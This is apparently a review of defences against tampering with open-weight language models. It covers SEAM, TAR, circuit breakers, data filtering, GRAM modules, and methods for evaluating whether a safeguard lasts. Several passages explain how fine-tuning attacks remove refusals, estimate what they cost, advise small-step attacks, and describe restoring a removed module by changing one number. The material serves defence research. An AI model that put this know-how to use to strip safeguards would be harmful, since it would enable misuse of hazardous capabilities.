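$$\Delta \ell_u \approx -\eta\; g_h \cdot g_u$$

The harmful error falls by 0.25 in each row of the next table, while the effect on the useful error depends on the angle between the gradients.

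| Gradient of the useful error, $g_u$ | Cosine | Change in harmful error | Change in useful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4), opposed | −1 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| (−4, 0), partly opposed | −0.6 | −0.25 | +0.12 |
| (4, −3), at right angles | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Harmful training damages the model's useful abilities by as much as the attacker gains when the gradients are opposed, and not at all when they are at right angles.

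In the middle row, the attacker can lower the harmful error by 0.16 and leave the useful error unchanged by changing only the second weight, by −0.04. A real model has billions of weights, so there will be many such directions unless the opposition is perfect. An attacker can look for them by training on harmful and useful examples together. Wang and colleagues tried this with a weight of up to 0.2 on the useful examples. The model's harmfulness score rose from 3.1 to 9.4, and its general ability recovered slightly, from 42.7 to 44.6 percent. An ordinary model under the same attack scored 65.7 for harmfulness, so the trap mostly held, but a heavier weight on the useful examples would have been a harder test.

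The opposition should also help honest users, since a training step that lowers the error on useful tasks raises the error on harmful ones. Consistent with this, after fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless requests that look sensitive, a SEAM model still refused 98 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary model.

Training the third term is difficult because the program needs to know how each gradient changes as the weights move. For 7 billion weights, a full table of these changes would have 49 quintillion entries. SEAM avoids building it by moving the weights a very small distance $\epsilon$ in a chosen direction $\delta$, computing the gradient again and using the difference:

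$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon\delta) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

$H$ is the table that the program never has to write out. Each training step needs about six gradient calculations, or about 3,000 over SEAM's 500 steps. Wang and colleagues consider the training time acceptable compared with that of the other defences they ran.

### How well the trap holds

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B Chat for 250 steps with 1,000 harmful examples, and repeated each attack 20 times. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 100, and they measured general ability as average accuracy on four standard tests. Before the attacks, both models scored 5.0 for harmfulness and about 51 percent for ability.

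| Learning rate | Harmfulness, ordinary | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, ordinary | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2% | 26.6% |

At the lower rates, the SEAM model kept refusing. At the two highest, it collapsed and answered a question about poisons with only a string of unconnected short words. The trap is essential against strong attacks. When Wang and colleagues cut the trap's weight $\beta$ to a hundredth of its normal value, the attack at a rate of 0.0001 raised harmfulness to 67.5 and left ability at 47.3 percent.

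The SEAM paper counts an attack as successful if harmfulness ends above 10 and ability above 30 percent. No attack in its main comparison succeeded, though some came very close. One that took 12,500 tiny steps ended with harmfulness at 9.9 and ability at 39.2 percent. Three results elsewhere in the paper exceed both thresholds. Llama 3.2 3B reached 17.5 with 40.4 percent ability, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 12.6 with 35.5 percent. Llama 2 reached 11.7 with 49.7 percent when the attacker used categories of harm that SEAM had not trained on. These harmfulness scores are still far below the 77 and 78 of the ordinary Llama 3 models under the same attacks. The results suggest that SEAM weakens attacks more reliably than it stops them, and that a careful attacker would do best to take small steps and stop before the model collapses.

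The collapse is less of a deterrent than it sounds, because an attacker still has the original download and loses only one training run. They can start again from that copy with a lower learning rate, so they don't need to repair the destroyed model. When Wang and colleagues tried to repair one with 50 passes through 10,000 examples, its ability rose only from 24.5 to 25.8 percent.

SEAM's effect on ordinary ability varies by model. Llama 2 7B lost less than one point on the four tests, while Llama 3.1 8B lost more than six, falling from 61.5 to 55.2 percent. False refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 24 to 16 percent on Llama 2. Wang and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, and they say the method still needs checking on very large models.

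### Circuit breakers: scrambling harmful thoughts

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) takes a different approach, which involves neither simulated attacks nor opposed gradients. It changes the activations that a harmful request or answer produces, so that later layers can no longer use them to continue the answer. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = c_1 \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_h),\, h_0(x_h))\big) + c_2\,\lVert h_\theta(x_u) - h_0(x_u)\rVert$$

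where $x_h$ is harmful text, $x_u$ is text the model should handle as before, $h_0$ gives the original activations and $h_\theta$ the new ones. The first term turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. If some harmful passage used to produce the activations (1, 0), training might turn them into (0, 1), and a later layer that had learned to read the first number would find nothing there. The second term holds all other activations in place.

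The text on which training should leave the model unchanged includes ordinary refusals. Without them, the model became more robust but less capable. The method can also take effect partway through an answer, because it responds to harmful content wherever it appears. In a test that supplied the opening of a recipe for an illegal drug, the trained model's activations diverged from the original model's and often grew much larger.

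A developer could instead train an internal detector to recognise the original activations and stop the answer. Unlike a detector, circuit breakers are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model has to edit the weights to remove them.

Fine-tuning easily removes the protection that circuit breakers provide. TAR's refusal tests included a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with circuit breakers. Before tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against it only 1.4 percent of the time, and its conversation score was 8.0, almost the same as the ordinary model's 8.1. After the five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. This happens because the circuit-breaker training objective shapes the activations only at the released weights and does not control what happens once those weights change.

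Circuit breakers therefore suit the developer's own service, or the hospital's server if trusted hardware prevents the administrators from accessing the weights. Adding them also takes little compute, because each training step only compares activations from two versions of the model and doesn't simulate an attack.

### What TAR and SEAM take for granted

TAR and SEAM both make it hard for a model to learn from harmful examples. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that this assumes an attacker has to teach the model something new, which most harmful requests don't require because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. They drew harmful answers from models protected by TAR and by SEAM without any fine-tuning.

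Abliteration-resistant tuning is a proposed repair that is meant to keep a model safe after someone has erased its refusal direction. It reportedly lowers the success rates of such attacks by 10 to 20 percent.

The assumption is more reasonable for knowledge that the model lacks. If a developer has filtered hazardous documents out of the training data, an attacker has something to teach the model, and a method that obstructs teaching could add to the protection. TAR's knowledge version is an intermediate case, because it starts by scrambling the activations on hazardous text, but the model had already learned the knowledge and may retain some of it.

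Kuo and colleagues also measured how much the two defences degrade Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for honest users. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 68.0 percent for the ordinary model, 63.0 with SEAM and 47.4 with TAR. False refusals of clearly harmless instructions rose from 0.1 percent to 2.6 with SEAM and 2.4 with TAR. They trained TAR with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps instead of 64, so its own developers might have got a better result. Still, people who can choose among many free models have little reason to pick one that has lost 20 points, and an attacker can choose another model too.

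### Is a higher price worth having?

TAR's developers say that attackers can eventually get round it and that it should supplement other measures. Casper and colleagues think that developers can at most make safeguards onerous to remove. That can still be worthwhile, because many people who would misuse a model have little skill or patience. TAR's developers also argue that American law expects a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer whose safeguards anyone can remove in minutes may fall short of that.

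How good this argument is depends on how much the price rises. Suppose an attacker needs 3,000 steps to strip the safeguard from the developer's 70-billion-parameter model, and uses 64 examples of 500 tokens in each step. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the total is

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 32{,}000 \times 3{,}000 \approx 4 \times 10^{19}$$

An H100 GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ calculations a second would take about 28 hours to run the attack. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that would cost about $84. Training every weight takes more than a terabyte of memory, so the attacker would probably rent 16 GPUs and finish in under two hours.

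A safeguard that held for 500 steps would add $14 to the attacker's bill, and one that held for 50,000 would add about $1,400. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

The cost rises if the attacker has to search for settings that work. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, and 40 runs of 3,000 steps would cost about $3,400. The attacker also needs harmful examples and the skill to prepare them, and the time spent preparing them may cost more than the computing. This expense and effort would deter a curious teenager only until a professional team publishes a copy of the model with the safeguard removed.

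The cost of training the original model gives a better idea of how expensive a safeguard could make an attack. If the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the same arithmetic puts that cost at about $13 million. The 3,000-step attack costs less than a hundred-thousandth of that. A safeguard that forced the attacker to spend even 1 percent of the original cost, or $130,000, would rule out most individuals and many criminal groups. TAR's developers exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original cost, reasoning that such attackers could train their own model. The tested defences fail against attacks that cost far less than that.

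A safeguard that withstands a few hundred steps of fine-tuning is much more useful in the developer's own fine-tuning service, where the developer sets the learning rate and the number of steps. If tests show that refusals last for 500 steps at a given rate, the developer can stop every customer's job at 300. An attacker who wants more steps has to open new accounts or resubmit the trained copy, and the developer can watch for both.

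## Leaving the dangerous capability out

The attacks in the previous section were cheap because the released model already contained the knowledge the attacker wanted. If the developer keeps hazardous biology out of its model, an attacker who removes the refusals still has to train it on the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

### One decision against thousands of facts

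A model that refuses makes roughly the same decision for every harmful request, which is why training on ten examples can reverse that decision for hundreds of other requests. Facts don't carry over this way. Learning one virus's incubation period, for example, teaches a model almost nothing about another's.

A long task also needs many facts at once. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, each depending on a separate fact, and the model gets each fact right with probability $q$. It gets the whole procedure right with probability

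$$q^{20}$$

This is 36 percent if $q$ is 0.95, but less than 0.1 percent if $q$ is 0.7. An attacker who restores half of the missing facts may still have a model that nearly always fails. Success is more likely in real tasks, because a person can check some steps and a model can sometimes work out a missing fact from related ones. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that passes a filter.

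### Unlearning usually hides the knowledge

Unlearning is meant to get the same result from a finished model. A typical method trains the model to do badly on hazardous text and to behave as before on everything else. But this training only has to make the model answer as if it lacked the knowledge, and it can do that by disrupting a few late steps in the calculation while the facts stay in the weights.

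Tse and colleagues report that attackers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The model can't have learned the hazardous facts from examples on other subjects, so it must still have contained them after unlearning.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the difference between hidden and missing knowledge. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to rid them of biology knowledge. For one model, they included the biology articles in training and then applied an unlearning method called RMU. For another, they left out the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology. The researchers then fine-tuned both on data that was half biology, until each model predicted biology text as well as an ordinary one.

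The ordinary model's training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered model needed 85 million, well over half that amount, while the unlearned model needed only 13 million, about a tenth.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on much larger models. They removed text about subjects close to biological weapons, such as the genetics of dangerous viruses, and used harmless questions on those subjects as a stand-in for testing dangerous knowledge.

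The filter has two stages. The first searches every training document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 hazardous-biology documents. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier can check the rest and add the harmless ones to the training set.

In the main stage of training, though, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, 8.4 percent of the total. They used the classifier only in the weaker of two versions, and only for the last 50 billion of 550 billion training tokens. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Shilov and colleagues put the classifier's precision at 44 percent, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

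The filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, which would cost about $8,600 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Running the same filter over the invented developer's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $236,000, just under 2 percent of the estimated $13 million for training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They had to change the standard multiple-choice test of biology knowledge because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model doesn't see the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

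The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. They report that the models resisted the attack throughout, while earlier defences had lasted a few hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the biology knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breakers, a defence the researchers had applied to an unfiltered model for comparison.

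The amount of missing text probably explains much of this. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 47 billion tokens, and the attack put back less than 1 percent of that. But most of the removed text was irrelevant to the test, so 305 million better-chosen tokens might do more damage.

The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $100 at the same rate. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the data may be the real obstacle, since the stand-in dataset and its questions cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker with good data would still have to find an effective way to use it. The rewriting attack by Rosati and colleagues, described earlier, sped up relearning in one of these filtered models, so not every attacker would need 10,000 steps.

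O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents to contain errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' biology scores, perhaps because even false biology texts helped the models guess which answers sounded right.

### When the facts are in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because finding an answer in a passage is a general skill that filtering leaves intact. Anyone who downloads such a model can get the same effect by connecting it to a search engine.

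Circuit breakers help here because they also act on hazardous text in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breakers resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breakers.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could often read it without a model. The model is more useful to someone who has 50 papers and can't understand them.

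Filtering also does little to change how a model behaves. Several teams have removed toxic or other harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or obliging without precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact comes from a few documents that a filter can remove. Developers therefore still need refusal training for requests that require no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

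### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in 2025, also had filtered training data, but Casper and colleagues cite a finding that the filtering was ineffective. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from its earlier model GPT-4o, and reduced several biology datasets by about half.

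Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, because a fact that appears in ten documents will probably still appear in about five. A large model also learns more from each document than a small one, so it may need only a few to learn the fact. OpenAI's model, with roughly 120 billion parameters, was about 17 times the size of the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

The two results are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much text they removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that success depends on how a developer filters the data, and that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic within it. A buyer who is told only that a model was filtered should therefore ask what share of the data the developer removed and how well the model relearned the subject afterwards.

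### Giving the subject its own part of the network

A filter has to find nearly all the hazardous documents, and it also deprives trustworthy users of the knowledge. Gradient routing addresses both problems by training the model on the hazardous text but directing what it learns from that text into a part of the model that the developer can delete.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject. In the Wikipedia models, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, and the training program treats each group differently.

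- With text that is clearly hazardous, the program runs the whole network but updates only the reserved part.
- With text that is clearly harmless, it sets the reserved part to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- With text that the classifier isn't sure about, it trains everything in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

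The third rule makes the method tolerant of mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, a biology article that the classifier missed tends to change that part most, so deleting that part later removes what the model learned from the article. The researchers call this absorption.

The researchers measured leakage using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. That amounts to less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish leaking into the rest of the network, whereas with a filter all of it would have leaked. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these sizes are tiny.

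In tests on Wikipedia text, selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general ability. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science came closer, but it damaged those subjects more. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its being slightly worse overall, because masking lost the equivalent of 5 to 6 percent of the training computation.

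### GRAM: one core and several modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It keeps an ordinary feed-forward block in each layer, the core, and adds a small block beside it for each subject. The output of this part of the layer is

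$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of incoming activations, $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the added blocks, and each $m_i$ is a switch that is either 1 or 0. The core's switch is always 1. A module is the set of added blocks for one subject across all layers. These blocks switch on and off together.

Suppose that for one of the numbers in the list, the core gives 1.2, the virology block 0.7 and the cybersecurity block −0.4. With only the virology block on, the output is 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9. With all the added blocks off, the output is 1.2, the core's value alone.

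During training, the label on each batch of text decides which blocks run and which of them change.

When the program trains on a batch of virology papers, it runs the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, with probability 0.5 in the main experiment. The other modules neither run nor change. Letting the core learn from some of these batches improves the model but weakens the separation. In a smaller test, never updating the core on such batches gave the cleanest removal, and always updating it gave the best performance on the subjects to be kept.

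Each batch of general text runs through the core and updates its weights. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and has its weights updated. Without this step, the core works well alone, but switching on a module makes it perform worse because the modules have never processed general text.

After training, the developer can remove a subject by setting its switch to 0, or remove it permanently by deleting the module's weights from the file.

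### Measuring what a model has lost

Roland and colleagues measure ability by how well a model predicts text on a subject, and express the result as a compute ratio. Let $L(s)$ be the error of an ordinary model after $s$ training steps. If a model $M$ has error $\ell_M$ and the finished ordinary model has error $\ell_B$, then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L^{-1}(\ell_B)}$$

The function $L^{-1}$ converts an error into the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach it. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached $M$'s error after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The developer wants a ratio near 1 for subjects the model should keep and as low as possible for the others.

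Much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is ordinary English and scientific style, which a model can learn from other text. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model has 60 percent of the knowledge, and a filtered model's score is a better reference point than zero.

The next table shows this in a test with 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories. The subjects were story topics such as alien encounters. The last column gives the ratio after the researchers tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning the models on 128 stories about each one.

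| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, one model per topic | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model plus a LoRA correction per topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matches filtering in every column. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics, loses nearly all its effect after fine-tuning. The LoRA version has the lowest scores on the removed topics but is also worse at stories in general.

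In one example of removal, GRAM was given a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring noise outside his home. It continued the story with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on. With the module off, it had the boy look out and see tiny robots working in the fields.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and real text. The core learned from 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, learned from about 40 million tokens each. Lisp, a little-used programming language, stood in for a company's private code.

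GRAM again scored about as well as filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs for its five models, while GRAM needed one run, which took the same computation as training an ordinary model. The invented developer would pay about $65 million for filtering and $13 million for GRAM. GRAM's four switches also allow 16 combinations of modules, and switching on several modules together did not reduce performance on the kept subjects. LoRA corrections generally got worse when the researchers combined them.

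Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed relatively more of the unwanted subjects as the models grew. The trend is less certain at 2 and 5 billion parameters, because the researchers trained only one model per method at those sizes. They also changed GRAM's training procedure at 5 billion, which raised its score on the kept subject above the trend.

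Many documents have no reliable label. When the researchers hid the labels on half the training text, GRAM's ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat all the unlabelled text as harmless. GRAM instead trains the core and every module on unlabelled text, and each module apparently absorbs the material on its own subject. GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

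This test may slightly overstate how well GRAM works, because the hidden labels covered an arbitrary half of the text. A real classifier misses the documents that look least like its examples, and a module may absorb those less well. The Wikipedia experiment used a real classifier, so it is better evidence on this point, but it used a smaller model and a different method.

### A small test of recovery

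To test whether a removed subject would come back, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from that subject, about 0.5 million tokens, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. But O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models with nearly 600 times as many tokens, and this test doesn't show that GRAM would withstand an attack of that size. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery with more data.

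The test also got easier to pass as the models grew, because the amount of text the attacker used stayed the same while the models' training data increased. The attacker's half a million tokens equal about 1.3 percent of the 800-million-parameter model's training data on each subject, but only about 0.2 percent of the 5-billion-parameter model's. This accounts for some of the improvement with size.

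The LoRA comparison gives a better idea of what a well-supplied attacker could do. The researchers took a model that had never seen the virology papers and trained a LoRA correction on the full 40 million tokens. Its virology ratio rose to about 0.95. On the earlier assumptions, that training would take a single H100 about 15 minutes. The developer meant this procedure as a way to add a permitted subject, but an attacker can use it too.

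The virology papers came from a public archive, so anyone could collect them again. Leaving a subject out protects best when the hazardous text is rare, secret or hard to recognise, and much less when anyone can find it with a few search terms.

### Who gets the module

If the invented developer trained its model with GRAM, each of the four offers could include different modules. In the 5-billion-parameter experiment, a module was about 7 percent the size of the ordinary model. At that proportion, a virology module for the developer's model would have about 5 billion weights and take up 10 gigabytes.

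In the developer's own service, the server switches modules on or off for each request according to the user's account. A vetted vaccine researcher gets the virology module, and everyone else gets only the core model. A jailbreak can't turn the module on, because prompts have no effect on the switch. An attacker would have to steal or borrow a vetted account, so the developer should keep refusals and filters on for vetted users too. Copies for fine-tuning customers should leave the module out unless the customer has permission to use it.

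O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler way to give trusted users access. Because a filtered model can use facts in its prompt, the service could let vetted users search a database of restricted documents. The model needs no special training for this, and the developer can update the database at any time. This approach probably works less well for problems that require a broad grasp of the subject than for those that can be solved by looking up a fact.

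The hospital should get a virology module only if its doctors need one. Trusted hardware could hold the module's switch at 0 by making that setting part of the approved software, but an administrator with an interposer might defeat the hardware, so leaving the module off the machine is safer. The same applies to the phones, where leaving it out also saves memory.

The free download must leave the module out. Roland and colleagues showed how little protection a switch gives by replacing it with a dial $t$ between 0 and 1:

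$$h_{\text{out}} = \text{core}(h_{\text{in}}) + t \cdot \text{module}(h_{\text{in}})$$

As they raised $t$, the model's virology improved steadily, reaching a ratio of about 0.98 at $t = 1$, while its general ability stayed the same. Someone who downloads a model with the module switched off can therefore restore the whole subject by changing one number, without any training, which is easier than removing a refusal. The developer also has to check that no earlier copy of the full file has leaked, because the missing module would fit any copy of the core.

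Leaving a dangerous capability out of a downloadable model makes the model less useful to honest users. A virologist who needs to work offline, or who lives in a country where the developer doesn't vet users, gets a model that is worse at virology than the one paying customers can use.

### Skills that serve attack and defence alike

Dangerous knowledge in biology is fairly easy to separate out, because a hospital chatbot rarely needs to know how a virus becomes more transmissible. But the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with that needed to make a weapon, so a module that holds one will hold much of the other. GRAM lets the developer choose who gets access to that module.

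Cybersecurity is harder to leave out, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers and both rely on a general ability to read and write code. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems. Removing it made the model worse at predicting such papers, but Roland and colleagues didn't test whether the model became worse at breaking into computers. A strong programming model without the module might still find flaws by reading code. To prevent that, the developer would have to put programming itself in a removable module, and few people would want a model that couldn't program.

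Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible by any method. Developers should therefore expect leaving the capability out to work much less well for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

### The distance to a full-sized model

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The invented developer's model is 14 times as large and trained on 150 times as much text, which takes roughly 2,000 times as much computation. The favourable trends might continue at that scale, but they come from models too small to do anything dangerous. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so they too measured only how well the models predict text.

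Filtering mistakes also become more serious as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite work on poisoned training data in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as model size increased. If the same is true of hazardous facts, a filter that misses one hazardous document in a hundred could be good enough for a small model but useless for a large one, because the larger training set contains far more of them.

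Commercial models are trained further after the main stage to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. None of the GRAM models had this training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would preserve the separation or gradually move knowledge between the modules and the core.

A developer can't easily correct a bad choice, because filtering and GRAM both have to be in place before the main training begins, and a failure may show only when training ends. If the developer then finds that knowledge of the subject is still in the model, it can fall back on unlearning, keep the model on its own servers, or spend another $13 million and start again.

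## Testing a safeguard and deciding on release

Before the invented developer posts its model as a free download, it needs to know how the model will behave after someone has tampered with it. The usual safety test measures only how often the model refuses harmful requests before any tampering. On one set of long-form biology questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy outscored human experts on the same questions.

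An evaluator therefore has to attack the model well, because a safeguard will seem stronger than it is if the evaluator leaves out or badly runs an attack that would have broken it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by repeating the published tests of two defences, TAR and RepNoise. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, while RepNoise trains a model until harmful text produces activations that resemble random noise. Small changes to the tests could make both defences much less effective.

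### Stating the attacker's access and budget

The evaluator first writes down what the attacker can change and what resources they have. A customer of the developer's fine-tuning service can choose the examples but not the learning rate. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can change every weight and activation, and can try as often as they like. The limits on the attacker's resources should cover harmful examples, skill and the number of attempts as well as computing power.

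A weak defence can easily seem strong if evaluators test it only against weak attackers and the published claim omits that limit. RepNoise's developers tested it within a modest range of learning rates and noted that high ones could break it. They also excluded attackers who delete weights instead of retraining them. Qi and colleagues accept such limits as long as the claim states them. They point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" does not specify what attacks it will withstand.

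### Choosing the attacks and searching their settings

Research on tamper resistance has mostly tested fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this isn't enough, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations, which takes far fewer resources and leaves the weights unchanged. Tests should also include fine-tuning on harmless data, since honest users will do it. A defence tested only against the kind of attack it was built for will look strong even if other kinds would defeat it.

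Each attack also has settings, such as the learning rate and how it changes during training. An attack that fails with one setting may work with another, so the evaluator has to try different ones. TAR's developers kept the learning rate constant, except in one attack that first raised it over 30 steps. Qi and colleagues added an attack that raised it to the same level over 100 steps and then gradually lowered it. They report that small changes like this can greatly alter the results, as can running the same attack with a different training program.

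An attack's result can also vary by chance from one run to the next. The original RepNoise test always presented the attacker's examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code and settings, shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs did almost as much damage as the attack did to an undefended Llama 2 7B Chat. If an attack works in one run out of five, an evaluator who runs it once has an 80 percent chance of missing it. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11 percent. Some 1,000-step attacks with shuffled examples also defeated TAR, which fits its developers' finding that protection became unreliable near that length.

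### Measuring harm and remaining ability together

A tampered model that answers every request with nonsense has stopped refusing, but it is of little use to a criminal. The evaluator therefore has to measure both how harmful the answers are and how capable the model remains.

TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, measures harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and on how specific and convincing its answer is. A model could average 0.74 by answering every request fairly well, or by giving excellent answers to about three-quarters of them and refusing the rest, so the average alone doesn't show what share of requests it answered.

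For ability, TamperBench uses 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It then selects the most harmful result among those that keep at least 90 percent of the model's original ability:

$$H_{\text{worst}} = \max_{a,\,c}\; S(M_{a,c}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(M_{a,c}) \ge 0.9\,U(M)$$

$M$ is the model before tampering, and $M_{a,c}$ is the model after attack $a$ with settings $c$. $S$ is the harm score and $U$ is the ability score. Suppose the model starts at 45 percent on MMLU-Pro, so the ability floor is 40.5 percent. If one setting gives a harm score of 0.95 but lowers ability to 20 percent, and another gives 0.83 and leaves ability at 42 percent, TamperBench reports 0.83 because the first setting falls below the floor. When settings were chosen for the highest harm score without the floor, an attack that changed every weight of Qwen3-8B cut its ability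 from 59 to 18 percent.

An evaluator can also mistake formatting errors for safety, because a model that knows the answer but gives it in the wrong format may score as if it knew nothing. Hossain and colleagues traced 8 percentage points of TAR's loss on MMLU-Pro to such errors. In a test of hidden dangerous knowledge, the same errors would make the defence look better than it is. Qi and colleagues found that a small change to the standard wording around each question could also alter their results.

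In the preprint of the same study, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) also observed that scores on WMDP can be unrelated to whether a model has lost the knowledge. WMDP is the multiple-choice test of weapons-related subjects on which TAR's main claim rests. An evaluator should therefore ask for written answers as well, and measure how much the defence itself has reduced the model's ability before any attack.

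### Reporting the worst case and letting outsiders repeat it

An average over attacks can hide a complete failure. If eight of nine attacks reach a harm score of 0.1 and the ninth reaches 0.9, the average is about 0.19, but an attacker will use the ninth. The average still gives some indication of how long a person would have to search for an attack that works, so TamperBench reports both the average and the highest score.

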